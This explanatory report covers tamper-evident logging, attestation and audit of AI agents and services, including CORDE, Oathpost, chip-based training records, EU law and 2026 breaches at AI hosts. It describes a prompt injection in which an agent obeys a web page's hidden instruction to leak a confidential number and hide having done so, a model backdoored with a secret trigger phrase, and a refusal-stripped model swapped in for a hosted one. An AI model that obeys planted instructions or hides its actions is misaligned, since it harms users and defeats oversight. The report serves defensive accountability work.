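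When nobody can refuse an unlogged action, an independent second record may still expose gaps. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log contains three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain verify. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The comparison suggests that the log is missing an entry, although someone else may have sent the fourth email from that account. The second record also has to be made at a point that events can't bypass. In this example, the gateway's record is complete only if no email can leave by another route.

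### Logging before data leaves the machine

An agent may make dozens of requests to outside services during one task, and a user may want to know what each of them revealed. The system CORDE, which Shiina and four colleagues describe in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, makes a log entry a condition of every disclosure. The agent runs inside a TEE, and a user's data may leave only in this order:

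1. The agent's software prepares a declaration containing the user's identity, the exact data, the recipient and the reason.
2. It sends the declaration to a ledger that runs in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger adds the declaration to its history and confirms this.
4. The agent's software sends the same data to the same recipient.

Without the confirmation, the data stays inside. The rule also covers data the provider wants for itself, for instance to investigate a fault, and everything the agent derives from the user's data, such as a summary or search query.

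A programmer could easily forget to call the ledger, so CORDE wraps user data in a type that the functions for sending data don't accept. A confirmed declaration converts the data to a type those functions do accept, and the program can send each converted value only once. A separate checker looks for other ways the data could leave the program, such as being written to a file. The checker took less than eight minutes to analyse the test agent and the code libraries it calls.

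Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with a leak. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to anyone. She then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden malicious instruction to open another web address that included the number and not to mention doing so. The agent followed the instruction and replied with only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the user's declarations contained the full address, including the number.

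### Why two genuine ledgers can hide a leak

The ordering rule prevents a disclosure without a declaration, but the provider could still try to hide the declaration afterwards. CORDE's ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. To read them, the user sends a fresh random number, and the ledger signs it together with the latest position, say 12. If the user then receives valid records for positions 1 to 12, no declaration is missing.

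This check fails if the provider runs two ledgers:

```
Agent       writes to    ledger A:  1, 2, 3 (the leak)
User        reads from   ledger B:  1, 2
```

Both ledgers run the approved software in genuine TEEs, so both pass remote attestation. The measurement identifies the software, which any number of machines can run. Ledger B's signed statement that its latest position is 2 is true.

CORDE distinguishes the ledgers by their keys. Each ledger creates its own key pair when it starts, and the agent's software uses only one ledger key for as long as it runs. Before sending any data, the user's program checks the agent's measurement and gets the ledger key that the agent uses. The program later accepts only records that verify under that key, so it rejects records from ledger B.

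Stored conversations need the same protection, because another copy of the agent could open them while the user is offline and write to a different ledger. The ledger therefore holds their decryption key and releases it only to agents that run the approved software and write to that ledger.

Unlike a log of model releases, this ledger doesn't have to show everyone the same history. Each user needs only the declarations about her own data, so the provider can give every business customer a separate ledger.

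### What CORDE costs and assumes

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of tests in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The model, Qwen3-32B, ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 96 | 96 |

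The declarations made tasks take 0.44% longer. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which adds up to 0.8 seconds per task, and the model's computation took almost all the remaining time. With a model ten times as fast, the same declarations would add about 5%. The tool server kept its own record of requests during the test, and all 13,402 matched the users' declarations one to one. When the team made the ledger fail on purpose, the corresponding requests didn't go out.

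The guarantee holds only if the TEE hardware can withstand attacks by the provider, which the physical attacks of 2025 put in doubt. Someone also has to review the software behind the approved measurements, including the program that runs the model, which the automatic checker doesn't check. The design doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider avoids anything that would visibly damage users' trust. A provider that didn't care about their trust could declare an encrypted message that only it can read. It could also destroy the ledger after a leak. The user's next request for records would then fail, but she couldn't tell sabotage from a crash.

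### Records that survive a crash

A system that logs each decision before responding can still lose entries if its database reports records as saved before they reach the disk. Shaw (2026) tested this in *No Decision Without a Record* with Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error if it can't.

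Shaw ran the service 70 times, 65 of them with a deliberate fault such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. A separate program compared the answers clients received with the chain and found no decision missing across 155,946 requests. Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed records before saving them. In five runs with a database crash, seven decisions disappeared after clients had received them. The chains still passed verification, because losing the newest entries leaves every remaining link intact.

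The faults did produce extra entries. In 287 cases the chain contained a decision that never reached the client, and in 4,548 cases the answer came after the client's two-second limit. The chain therefore records the service's decisions but doesn't show what the agent did. An auditor who wants to know whether an approved refund went out also needs the payment system's records. CORDE's ledger has the same limitation, because the network can fail between the declaration and the sending of the data.

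Safe recording limits how quickly agents can get decisions. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays grew too long, although Shaw measured this on a single laptop and built both the service and the program that checked it.

A system that refuses to act without a record stops working when the log does, so some designs let actions continue and record the gap later. Oathpost does this by default, unless the customer chooses the strict setting. Shaw cites a draft submitted to the IETF that recommends letting actions continue where software only observes an agent, and other drafts that require a record before high-risk actions or approvals take effect. Letting actions continue suits a company that is looking for faults in its own agents. It is a poor basis for assuring outsiders that everything was logged, because an operator could cause a log outage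 whenever it wanted to act without a record.

### Who writes an agent's record

For most agents, only the operator's software writes the record of what they did. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. According to Zhao, a hash chain over such a record exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers inserted, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

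Several proposals from 2026 move the recording to another part of the system. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which runs on the user's own computer. Agents have to act through a small trusted program, the kernel, which blocks anything they have no permission to do and logs the rest in a Merkle tree. This protects the user from the agent, but the user can still stop the kernel, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. An employer or a court would therefore have little reason to rely on the record unless someone else had kept its checkpoints.

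*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) covers the requests that models send to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Its software describes each request in a manifest, checks it against the organisation's rules and signs it. The tool runs only if the signature is valid. The log records only accepted requests, so an investigator could not learn from it what else an agent tried to do. The design also does not guard against dishonest insiders, so it suits a company protecting itself better than an outsider checking the company.

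*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's own software writes the log records and a security chip signs a statement tied to each one. The statement covers the digest of the action's outcome and a measurement that identifies the model, so the check fails if someone swaps the model or changes the recorded outcome. But the software can still act without writing a record, and the chip then signs no statement for that action.

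*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a system in which a TEE signs a bundle for each grant proposal, linking the digest of the submitted file to the model, the scoring rubric and the result. This system has an advantage over the others because applicants know that an evaluation should exist and can complain if they receive no bundle. But the bundle alone doesn't rule out repeated evaluations. The agency could run the model five times and keep the score it preferred, unless the system logged every run or refused to evaluate the same file twice.

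| Proposal | What it records | Who writes the record | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORDE | User data that leaves the TEE | A ledger in a second TEE | 723 agent tasks, plus deliberate failures |
| Oathpost | Decisions on tool calls | The service that decides | 70 runs on one laptop |
| PunkGo | Agents' actions on a personal computer | The kernel on that computer | About 400 actions per second, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds |
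| Signed tool manifests | Accepted tool requests | Software between the model and the tools | Up to 50,000 manifests; rejected over 98.7% of invalid ones |
| Action evidence packages (Sokolov) | Actions, approvals and outcomes | The agent's own software | Four cases on an emulated security chip |
| Grant evaluation | Submission, model, rubric and result | Software in the TEE | None; a design only |

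### Chips that record training

For the training of large models, the chips themselves could be the point that a laboratory can't avoid. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that would let governments check whether companies, or other governments, follow agreed rules on training:

1. Built-in software on each specialised AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
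2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that belongs to each snapshot. They can work with digests, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its weights.
4. The inspectors and the developer check that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot.
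5. Governments track the chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can assemble a secret stock.

The chips create a second record, which inspectors compare with the developer's own. A snapshot without a valid transcript would suggest a hidden training run. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips and left a snapshot on each, a sample of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95).

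Shavit's proposal is an outline with unsolved technical problems. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. The proposal also doesn't cover small training runs. After training, people can copy the weights undetectably and run them on unmonitored hardware. The chips might therefore provide evidence that the provider trained X, but not that it served X for a weekend.

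*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes hashing devices that would extend hardware checks to models in use. They could also cover a laboratory's internal use, provided the laboratory had no other machines that could run the model.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment postponed these duties, which were to start on August 2, 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

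None of these articles requires a hash chain, an outside witness or a public log, so under them a provider could keep its logs in a database that its own staff can edit. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. Whether the articles apply to R4 depends on what people use it for. Even if they do apply, they concern events during the system's operation and don't require the provider to publish the digest of each model it serves.

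Guidance goes further than the law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident. An IETF working group's draft on AI agent identity requires implementers to keep tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that the draft creates no legal duty.

Technical standards could still change what companies do under the Act, because the law presumes that a system following an official European standard meets its requirements. As of October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Zhao found that the logging standard was awaiting approval in late September. If its final text calls for tamper-evident records, many companies will have a reason to keep them even though the Act doesn't require them.

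## Whether what was logged is safe to rely on

Software can have a flaw that exposes users' messages, and a model can be dangerous, even if the provider logs everything it runs, all readers see the same entries, and the user's app checks the server against them. Log operators and witnesses don't look for such problems, and transparency.dev warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs". Someone has to examine the entries, and someone has to act if one is false or harmful.

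### Who can test a claim

Google's TrustFabric team teaches log designers to identify four roles, using a method called the Claimant Model. The claimant makes a claim, the believer relies on it, the verifier can find out whether it is true, and the arbiter acts if it is false. For a web certificate, the claimant is the certificate authority, which claims that it may certify a certain key for a certain domain. The browser is the believer, and the domain's owner is the verifier, because only the owner can tell whether the claim is true. Browser makers are the arbiters, because they can stop trusting the authority.

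One log entry can contain several claims. Google TrustFabric's *claimant model tutorial* describes PhoneCo, an invented company that logs the digest and version number of each phone update. PhoneCo's own security team can check that the digest is right and that no two updates share a version number. PhoneCo also claims that the update works properly and has no known weaknesses, but checking this requires a security company able to analyse the update for malware.

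The number of possible verifiers also varies by claim. According to Google TrustFabric's *claimant model questions*, a worksheet for designers, any competent security company could recognise a malicious phone update, but only the phone's manufacturer could recognise an update that someone else had logged in its name. If the manufacturer doesn't check the log, nobody will find that update. Simple claims don't need a specialist. For example, the phone's update program can check for duplicate version numbers before it installs anything.

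The table applies the model to the kinds of entry discussed so far.

| Entry | Claim | Who can test it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | The authority may certify this key for this domain | The domain's owner | Browser companies |
| Go module | This version has only one digest | Anyone with a full copy of the log | Go's maintainers and users |
| Signed software | Nobody but the publisher produced it | The publisher | No official body |
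| AI server image | It comes from the published source code | Anyone who can rebuild it | The app's maker |
| AI server image | It keeps users' messages private | Security reviewers | The app's maker |
| Secret weights | The model is safe enough to use | Testers with access | The app's maker, or a regulator with the power to intervene |

For signed software, Sigsum's *Claimant model* notes that a publisher that makes a false claim loses only its reputation. This is more of a problem for AI services whose provider also makes the app, because the same provider makes the claim, writes the program that relies on it, and decides what happens when a reviewer finds a fault.

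A verifier also needs to know what the provider claims by logging an entry. If the entry for R4 contains only a digest and a name, it might mean that the provider released these weights, that it tested them, or that it considers them safe. The institute can't disprove a claim that the provider never made, so transparency.dev advises designers to state what claim is made with each entry and who can check it.

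### Why monitors read the whole log

A monitor could ask the log operator for every entry under a given name, but it would have no proof that the answer was complete. Suppose many publishers share a log of 1,000 entries, eight of which belong to the provider: R1 to R7 and the untested model X. The institute searches for the provider's name, and the operator's search service returns R1 to R7, each with a valid inclusion proof. The proofs show that these seven entries are in the log, but not that the provider has no others. The tree arranges entries by order of arrival, so X could be at any of the other 993 positions.

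If the institute downloads all 1,000 entries, it can rebuild the tree and compare the root hash with the one in the checkpoint. If the two match, the institute can safely search its own copy. transparency.dev describes a program that does this for Go's module log. The program copies the log into a local database, checks the copy against the log's checkpoint, looks for module versions with more than one digest, and keeps fetching new entries.

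A verifiable map can make searches trustworthy. It is a tree that arranges entries by name, so it can prove that a search returned everything the map holds under a given name. But somebody still has to read the whole log to check that the map contains every entry.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Many website owners rely on a monitoring service to read the logs for them, and that service can fail too. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It also operates 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the internet addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. An attacker with one of these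 certificates and its private key could have posed as the service to any device that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept.

The certificates were in public logs. The first dates from February 18, 2024, and the earliest public report in Cloudflare's timeline is from September 1, 2025, more than 18 months later. Fina had revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one from May 2025 remained valid for over three months.

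Cloudflare gives three reasons why it missed the certificates. Its monitor sent no alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. The company also receives so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't review them all by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. For the same reason, it had not switched on alerts for every domain it owns.

The companies acted quickly once they recognized the problem. Cloudflare had misjudged two earlier reports, but its team noticed a message on a public mailing list at 10:59 UTC on September 3. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, was blocking the certificates it knew of by 21:27 that day, and Fina revoked the remaining ones the next morning. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices had never trusted Fina by default.

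The thread that started with Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, shows what outsiders can learn from a log and what they need an address's owner to confirm. Youfu Zhang listed three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid, but could write only that the requester was "highly unlikely" to have shown control of the address. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare then confirmed that Fina had no permission to issue them. By the next day, other readers had searched the logs for Fina's certificates and found more that looked wrong, including one for an address assigned to Oracle and several for addresses on private networks.

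Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, which Fina said it had issued for internal tests. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't, so an attacker could have kept the certificates out of the logs and those programs would still have accepted them.

A log of AI software could become just as noisy. If the provider adds a server image every week and a system prompt every few days, a reader could easily overlook the entry for X. The institute's monitor could instead raise an alert for any weights no tester has signed.

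### Reproducible builds

A domain's owner can recognise a false certificate by reading it, but checking a server image takes far more work. Reviewers prefer to read the source code that programmers write, but the computer runs a binary, the machine instructions that a build process produces from that code. If nobody can confirm that the binary came from the published source code, a provider could publish harmless code and run a binary that also copies every message to another machine.

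A reproducible build makes that connection, because anyone can repeat it and get the same bytes:

1. The verifier downloads the exact version of the source code that the log entry names.
2. She installs the same compiler, build tools and code libraries, each identified by its digest.
3. She runs the build.
4. She hashes the result and compares it with the digest in the log.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A tool may write the current time into the binary, or combine files in whatever order the disk supplies them. The digests then differ, and no one can tell from them whether the cause was a timestamp or a backdoor. Developers have to remove these harmless variations before comparing digests can help detect tampering.

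Each entry in the firmware log for the USB armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, records the source code version, the build tools and the digest of the resulting binary. A verifier can use these to rebuild the binary and compare its digest with the logged one. Sigsum points out that with reproducible builds, any interested party can be a verifier. Users then no longer depend on the publisher to notice a false entry.

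Researchers who inspect the server images for WhatsApp's Private Processing receive binaries, and Trail of Bits found that making those images fully reproducible remained difficult. The researchers can still confirm that a binary's digest is in the log and reverse-engineer the binary, but this is slow, and they may miss a function that would have been obvious in the source code. A review of the source code is also less useful to outsiders, because they have to trust Meta's claim that the servers run the code that was reviewed.

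Publishing build instructions achieves little until someone follows them. For example, *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), by the makers of a journal app, describes a TEE service whose public build instructions identify every input by its digest. Anyone can recompute the image's measurements from a published file. As of November 18, 2026, no outsider had rebuilt the image or audited the design.

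The same service shows why a matching binary isn't necessarily safe. In November its developers replaced an image that had two security flaws, one in the operating system's kernel and one in the way the model server loads media. They kept the old image running while users updated their apps, and even updated apps could connect to it because they accepted the measurements of both images. Rebuilding the old image would have reproduced both flaws. A rebuild would also reproduce any backdoor the compiler inserted, since every verifier uses the same compiler.

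Model weights have no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. To rebuild R4, the institute would need the provider's training data and a very large number of chips. Even then, the chips might add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences would produce different weights and therefore a different digest.

### What a digest of secret weights can prove

R4's weights are private, so outsiders can see only their digest. As long as users' apps check the digest, nobody can swap the weights unnoticed. The digest also makes later inspection possible. If a regulator asks for the model that answered users in September, an inspector can hash the file and check that it matches the log entry from that month.

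A recent attack shows why protection against substitution matters. In November 2026, an intruder replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model served by the hosting company Prime Intellect, with a copy that someone had modified to remove its refusals. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tokenizer, chat template and serving configuration stayed the same. When Prime Intellect later tested the copy on two capability benchmarks, the scores had not changed, but the copy refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks.

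The modified weights have a different digest. If measured software had hashed the weights on loading and customers' programs had checked the attested result, those programs would not have connected. DeepSeek's weights are public, but the check would also work for secret weights because the customer needs only the digest.

The digest doesn't preserve the model, however. If the provider deletes R4, an inspector can establish only that the provider failed to produce the file. A digest can also expose a short private artifact, such as a system prompt, because someone who guesses the wording can hash the guess and look for a match in the log. Including a secret random number in the hash prevents this, as it does for datasets, but the provider then has to keep that number for inspectors.

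Judging whether R4 is safe falls to people with access to it, who usually work under a contract that restricts what they may publish. They can sign a report that names the model's digest, but outsiders can't repeat the tests. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the reviewers were competent, independent, and allowed by contract to report what they found.

Even these reviewers can't read weights as they would read source code. A developer could train a model to behave well until a secret phrase appears in a prompt, and then to follow dangerous instructions. Reviewers wouldn't find the phrase as text in the file, because the behaviour would depend on small adjustments among billions of numbers. Tests that never used the phrase would be unlikely to reveal the behaviour. The model's digest, signature and attestation would still be valid.

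### Volunteer reviews of private AI services

Software is easier to inspect than weights, and volunteers have reviewed three companies that sell private access to AI models. Phala and NEAR AI run models inside TEEs, and Venice resells access to such models. Much of the code is public, and so is the attestation evidence. According to Miller, the reviewers collect that evidence and look for any way that whoever configures a server could change what the server runs or can reach without changing the attestation.

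The security company zkSecurity audited dstack in 2025, but Miller found no other professional audit of the software behind these services and no bug bounty programme for it. In November 2026, serious problems at all three companies became known.

#### Phala's server in developer mode

Dragos, a cybersecurity company, discovered that attackers were stealing prompts from AI hosting companies. Between July and November, it sent about two million prompts containing fake passwords and unique web links, then watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been inside three hosting companies for months, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them.

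OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI hosts, then removed three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three but links to an incident report from Phala, and Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them. Phala sells only TEE-based services, but its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. Miller believes a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

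Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported this kind of problem, in cases where Phala's production traffic passed through software in a development bypass mode. An automatic check would have been more useful than another report. The program that sends the prompt can refuse any server that doesn't prove it is running in production mode. For requests that came through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's software would have had to make this check, because the customers' programs connected only to OpenRouter.

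Phala lost much of its business as a result. In the month up to November 11, OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic. After that date, OpenRouter sent none. In the Claimant Model's terms, OpenRouter was the arbiter.

#### NEAR AI's open control route

At NEAR AI, the TEE was working, but an attacker broke into the software inside it. SGLang, the open-source program that served the models, has a route for updating model weights while the server is running. The route can run code contained in the data it receives, so administrators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI's configuration files never set one. A NEAR AI proxy was supposed to block outside requests, but a flaw let one through. The attacker used both weaknesses between November 6 and 8.

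Users could not have detected the attack through attestation, because the server had started with the approved software. According to NEAR AI, the attacker could have seen requests on that server on November 8, including confidential ones. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and took data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE.

The lack of a password was visible in public files, and reviewers had noticed it. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. It reported in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. By its own account, it didn't notice that one of the routes could run code or that the proxy had a flaw, and the attacker used both weaknesses.

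A reviewer could have found the proxy's flaw by sending forbidden requests from outside and checking that the proxy blocked each one. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of negative test. NEAR AI could also have set the password or removed the route. The route also matters for the claim about R4. If a provider can load new weights after start-up, the original measurement no longer identifies the model, unless the measured software checks every later set of weights against the log.

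#### Venice's replaceable key

Venice's flaw concerned the encryption of answers. The user's program encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and sends along a public key for encrypting the answer. That key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Someone in control of that server could therefore do this:

```
User sends:       encrypted prompt + user's key
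Server forwards:  encrypted prompt + attacker's key
TEE returns:      answer encrypted for the attacker
```

The attacker could read the answer, re-encrypt it with the user's key and pass it on without the user noticing. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the user's messages too. In both cases, the TEE would be genuine and its software approved.

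Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the problem, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who had built his own program for encrypting requests to Venice. The reviewers might have found it by listing every value that affects who can read the answer and checking who can change each one in transit. Venice could fix the flaw by having the user's program put the key inside the encrypted message, where the server can't replace it.

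### What the public evidence made possible

Defenders of these services reply that outsiders could work out what went wrong because much of the evidence was public. Miller could link to the lines in NEAR AI's configuration where the password was missing, and to teemoon's earlier warnings. Public logs also keep old attestations and code changes, so auditors can determine which software ran on a given day. NEAR AI says it will keep its code, dependencies and configurations public and examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

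Outsiders have far less evidence about ordinary AI hosts. The Hacker News reports that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those whose settings ruled out data collection or storage. The planted links revealed that someone had kept the prompts, but outsiders had no attested software to examine. Miller notes that services with TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three companies it removed, which include Phala. However, three companies are too few to show that services with TEEs are less secure.

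Public evidence helped these reviewers explain the attack on NEAR AI after it happened, although the decisive configuration had been available for months. The evidence doesn't identify the victims. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI had contacted the people whose accounts or agents the attacker accessed, but had not said whether it had told those whose requests passed through the server that day. The browser company Brave uses NEAR AI's TEEs for its assistant, and NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of the assistant's chats.
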